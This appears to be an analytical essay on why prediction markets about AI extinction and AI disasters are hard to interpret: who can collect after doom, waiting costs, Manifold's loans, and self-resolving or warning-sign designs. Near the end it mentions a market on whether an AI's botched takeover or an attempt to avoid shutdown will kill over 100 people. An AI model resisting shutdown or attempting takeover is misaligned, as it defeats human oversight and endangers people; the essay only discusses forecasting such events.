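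Some of this disorder may be peculiar to extinction questions, though small markets can be incoherent on any subject. In early 2025, traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. That is an error of only one point, on questions that each had fewer than 15 traders. The two questions on Barnett and Besiroglu's bets were in the right order both times, with the 2030 version at 1.9% and the 2026 version at 9% in September 2024, then 2% and 8% in February 2025. The pair win if no more than one of seven milestones has occurred by the deadline, so they can't win the 2030 version without also meeting the condition for 2026. Those markets were tiny too, but their traders could expect to be paid whichever way the bets went. This is only a handful of comparisons, but the eight-point gaps are all on questions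 where one side expects to be dead. A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls".

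## What does a price mean if the winners cannot collect?

Caplan got around the problem of collecting after doom by paying Yudkowsky in advance. Manifold traders can't do this, because the site pays the winners only when a question resolves. Suppose the question about the bet stands at 5%. A trader with spare mana has three choices:

| Choice | If the world survives | If Yudkowsky wins |
|---|---|---|
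| Buy a YES share for Ṁ0.05 | Loses Ṁ0.05 | Ṁ1 is due, but the trader is dead |
| Buy a NO share for Ṁ0.95 | Gains Ṁ0.05 | Loses Ṁ0.95, but the trader is dead |
| Keep the mana | Still has it | Has mana, but is dead |

Traders who care only about mana can ignore the last column, since they won't be alive to spend it. If the world survives, YES loses and NO wins, so these traders have no reason to hold YES until 2030, even if they think doom is 90% likely.

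A LessWrong post, *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With*, turns this into a general rule. Let E be the event a market asks about and X be extinction before the market pays out. Someone who cares only about worlds where they can collect should pay up to

P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) ÷ (1 − P(X)),

which is the probability of E given survival. If you put extinction at 10%, but at only 5% in a world where the next James Bond is British, a share in a British Bond is worth about 1.056 times its normal price to you (0.95 ÷ 0.90). If the event has no connection with extinction, the adjustment disappears. If the event is extinction itself, P(X | E) is 1 and the share is worth nothing. The post suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest real-money markets, don't ask whether humanity will go extinct.

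### Why some people still buy YES

One reason to buy YES is to resell it at a higher price. Polymarket has a question each year on whether Jesus Christ will return, and YES has often traded at around 3%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* explains how a buyer who doesn't expect him to return could still profit. In its example, someone buys YES at 3 cents and someone else buys NO at 97 cents. In November, the NO holder needs cash for a better bet on the New York mayoral election, so they sell at 95 cents. The YES holder can then sell at 5 cents.

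Someone could trade the AI question in the same way, by buying YES before an alarming AI release and selling afterwards, but this is risky. Yudkowsky's question about AI wiping out humanity stood at 21% on 27 September 2023, according to the title of another market listed on Accrue. By early 2025 it had fallen to 13%, so someone who bought at 21% and sold then would have lost more than a third of their stake.

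Other people buy YES to state a view or to have fun. Commenters on the Jesus post reported that several people had spent hundreds of dollars on YES, possibly as a joke. A joke bet costs less on Manifold, which gives users up to Ṁ25 a day for trading daily. Two days of bonuses at that maximum would cover the Ṁ50 bet that moved a small market from 5% to 10.6% in the earlier example. The price then stays there until someone spends mana to move it.

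### The cost of waiting

A trader who is certain of survival should, in principle, sell YES down to almost nothing. But the mana they spend on NO is stuck until the market resolves. In December 2026 there are about 3.07 years left. Buying NO when YES stands at 5% returns 5.3% in total (1 ÷ 0.95), or about 1.7% a year. If other markets yield 5% a year, the trader should buy NO only when YES is above

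1 − 1 ÷ 1.05^3.07 ≈ 14%.

So the price could stay at 10% even if every trader were sure that humanity would survive. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, to about 5% with a year left and 0.4% with a month left. A gradual fall in the price towards 2030 is therefore poor evidence that traders have become more optimistic about AI.

The same thing happens in real-money markets. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that a NO bet on Christ's return in 2025 paid 5.5% for the year. In June 2024, Polymarket put the Democrats' chance of winning Kentucky at 6.5%, but according to the Jesus post, the true figure was more like 1%. Traders who didn't bet against the Democrats passed up a fairly safe return of 16% a year.

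Economists disagree about how large this effect usually is. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews a 2012 model by Antweiler in which waiting pushes prices towards 50%, because the side that puts up more money loses more by waiting. Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in data from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. In Maresca's simulated markets, where language models traded on events with known probabilities, lengthening the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of bias. But language models may trade more rationally than people do, and his traders could collect their winnings whichever way the event went.

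The 14% is a limit for one kind of trader and doesn't predict where the price will settle. Someone with no better use for their mana should buy NO at almost any price. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* reports that a huge amount of mana sits unused in large accounts because the owners have left or can't find enough good bets. One active owner could push the price well below 14%.

### What loans change

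At the basic speed, Manifold lends a trader 1% of the mana still tied up in a position each day, interest-free, and the trader repays the loans when the market resolves. Half the stake comes back in 69 days. On average, each mana is tied up for about 100 days instead of the full 1,121.

This changes the threshold considerably. The table shows how high the YES price must be before someone certain of survival should buy NO, assuming they can claim every loan.

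| Yearly return on other markets | Without loans | With free loans at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 43% | 7.7% |

Loans never remove the cost completely, because the trader pays the whole stake before the first loan arrives. A commenter on the Jesus post notes that Manifold doesn't accept bets beyond 99%, so YES wouldn't fall below about 1% anyway.

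In practice, traders run out of loans because Manifold caps free loans at 100% of a user's equity (the value of their positions minus what they have borrowed) and at 5% of equity on any one market. At the overall cap, a loan on this question leaves less to borrow for other questions, and the threshold moves back towards the figures without loans. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a trader with about Ṁ126,000 in loans and only Ṁ200 to spend complained of "staring at 5%+ returns on 3-year market, and no way to invest". NO offers almost exactly that return here. The trader had been making about Ṁ4,000 a month on a net worth of Ṁ121,000, or roughly 40% a year, so they might have found better bets even with mana to spare. Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, but the interest over three years would exceed 30%, far more than the 5.3% they would earn on NO.

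Paying interest on positions would address the problem more directly. Kalshi and Polymarket both pay it, and in Maresca's simulations interest removed about 83% of the accuracy lost to a long wait. Manifold introduced 5% annual interest in January 2026, which would have cancelled most of the waiting cost in the 14% example. The site soon withdrew it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that even with interest, skilled traders would prefer bets that pay off sooner.

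### Do these prices contain any information?

Some traders treat extinction prices as opinion polls weighted by mana. This is roughly right when the price is below the threshold, because neither believers nor sceptics can then make a worthwhile profit by holding shares to the end. The price moves mostly because people are expressing themselves or hoping to resell. But the poll over-represents people who enjoy betting on doom, and anyone can vote as often as their mana allows. A commenter under *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement* doubted that the 2030 extinction market could represent even the average belief.

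Others, including the apparent creator of Manifold's any-cause question, think the incentives that normally reward accuracy do harm here. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* describes how people who overestimate an extinction risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens.

The arithmetic supports this view at high prices. Suppose every trader thinks doom by 2030 is 40% likely, and YES stands at 40%. NO would return 67% by January 2030, or about 18% a year, to anyone who survives. Even these traders should buy NO, since it is the only share they can ever collect on. Their buying would lower the price of YES although nobody had changed their mind. At 5%, NO would return only 1.7% a year, which is too little to interest most people. So a high price can't last long unless people are willing to lose mana. A low price is compatible with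 almost any belief, so it is weaker evidence of what traders think than a sustained high price would be.

There is a good case that the distortion is smaller than it looks for an ordinary question that closes in 2030. Most traders expect to survive and will bet as normal, loans reduce the cost of waiting, and the adjustment for survival is close to 1. This doesn't work for a question about extinction itself, because traders who expect to survive should sell YES to nearly zero. If they are right about the risk, the price will be right too, but if they are wrong, the market can't correct them in time. Loans make this worse by removing the waiting cost that keeps the price too high, which allows it to fall towards zero whatever the true risk is.

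### Could a YES holder ever collect?

Uploaded minds could collect on the any-cause question, but the bet's wording makes this harder. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, uploads also don't count towards whether the world has survived, and one passage refers specifically to "non-uploaded humans". However, Yudkowsky also needs the cosmic endowment to be going to waste, so he would probably lose if the uploads had the galaxies to themselves and were living well.

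YES could therefore pay a living holder only in a very odd world, where an AGI has taken nearly everything but kept a few uploads, or missed some people in a bunker or in space. Manifold would also have to be running, with somebody available to resolve the question.

These cases add very little to the price. A trader might think doom is 20% likely and that they would have a 1% chance of collecting if it happened. Their overall chance of collecting is then 0.2%, against an 80% chance of ordinary survival, so they should pay at most about Ṁ0.0025 for YES (0.002 ÷ 0.802), even if they would still want mana as an upload.

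### Markets that pay before the end

Manifold's current rules undermine Yudkowsky's plan to resolve his question N/A in 2027, because an N/A resolution takes back profits from earlier sales. A trader who buys 100 YES shares at 13% and sells them at 20% makes about Ṁ7, then loses it when the market resolves N/A. They keep only what they earned with the mana in between. Manifold also now reserves N/A resolutions for moderators and staff, and tells creators not to make markets that depend on them. At best, the price of such a market measures what traders expect other traders to think by 2027.

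A creator could settle the market at its closing price instead, which would let traders keep their gains. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that this creates a bubble, because the shares are worth only what the next buyer will pay. A 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled at its final prices and predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But its traders expected an ordinary market when they bet, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the design.

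A market that pays out based on another market's price can distort that price, as happened on Polymarket in February 2026. YES on Christ's return before 2027 had been trading at about 2.5 cents. Then a second market opened on whether that price would exceed 5 cents, and people began buying YES in the original market. The price peaked at 4.7 cents, and the second market settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trades, InGame reported. The lawyer Ted Frank, quoted in Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket*, said bettors were pushing up the odds to cash in on their other bet. The Manifold market on Yudkowsky's bet also has a side market, on whether its price will be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it was in September 2023, when it was 21%.

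Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful version. After each forecast, the market ends with some fixed probability. It scores most participants on how closely their forecast matches the final one, which comes from someone who has seen more information than they had. This gives people a reason to report honestly even if no one ever observes the outcome. The design can pool what traders know about AI, but it can't correct an error they all share.

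Another approach is to ask survivors what the risk had been. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability of AI catastrophe people should have assigned in 2023. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. Someone who believes in doom could still win this market. But the experts will all have survived, which may lead them to underestimate the danger. The payout is also so distant that, if other markets yield 5% a year, a certain Ṁ1 in 2100 is worth about Ṁ0.03 today.

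### Disasters with survivors, and warning signs

The Manifold user ScroogeMcDuck created a series of questions on AI disasters by death toll, most of which would leave plenty of people alive to collect. One copy of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* shows the whole series:

| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
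| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

These prices are in a sensible order, and one commenter wanted such markets to replace the "tired" ones on extinction. But it is hard to infer the chance of extinction from them. Extinction would count as a billion deaths, but traders should price only the outcomes they would survive. If the true chance of a billion deaths were 10%, and half of that came from extinction, the price should be only about 5.3%, which is the 5% chance of a billion deaths without extinction divided by the 95% chance that extinction doesn't happen.

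Extending the curve beyond a billion deaths works only if AI disasters come in a smooth range of sizes, which Yudkowsky apparently doubts. A user replying to him under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* asked what would make the death toll jump from nobody to everybody, but the thread contains no answer. If Yudkowsky is right, the market on a billion deaths estimates the chance of an unusual kind of accident and leaves out most of the danger.

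The definitions are also unsettled, since ScroogeMcDuck hadn't decided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. Few people trade in these markets, and the question about ten million deaths had only nine traders. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a separate market with eight traders, prices implied a 15% chance of a million deaths before 2040, compared with 25% in ScroogeMcDuck's series. The separate market's stricter rules may explain some of the gap, since they require that the operators could not have foreseen the AI's actions.

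Robin Hanson suggested trading something that keeps its value until close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked for years and always occupied, with tickets for a place on a given date. Some tickets would be valid only after a particular event, such as the United States and Russia breaking off relations. If their price rose relative to tickets for an ordinary resort on the same terms, traders would be expecting a disaster that the shelter could protect them from. This might work for a pandemic, but the prices would reveal little about the risk from an AI that could find the mine.

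Markets on warning signs avoid most of these payment problems because they can settle while life goes on as usual. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* favours them because near misses happen repeatedly, so both excessive optimists and excessive pessimists lose money. One Manifold question, which stood at 27% with 54 traders on Accrue in June 2026, asks whether a botched AI takeover, or an AI's attempt to avoid shutdown, will kill more than 100 people before 2050. Kendiukhov created a market on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. That market would measure Yudkowsky's public statements, which could change even if the danger did not.

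To get from the chance of a warning sign to the chance of doom, we also need to know how likely doom is with and without the sign. A botched takeover might make people safer by frightening governments into action. If AI, like Yudkowsky's Neptune probe, allows no second chance, the first serious takeover attempt could succeed, and the market on botched attempts would still be trading at 27% the day before.
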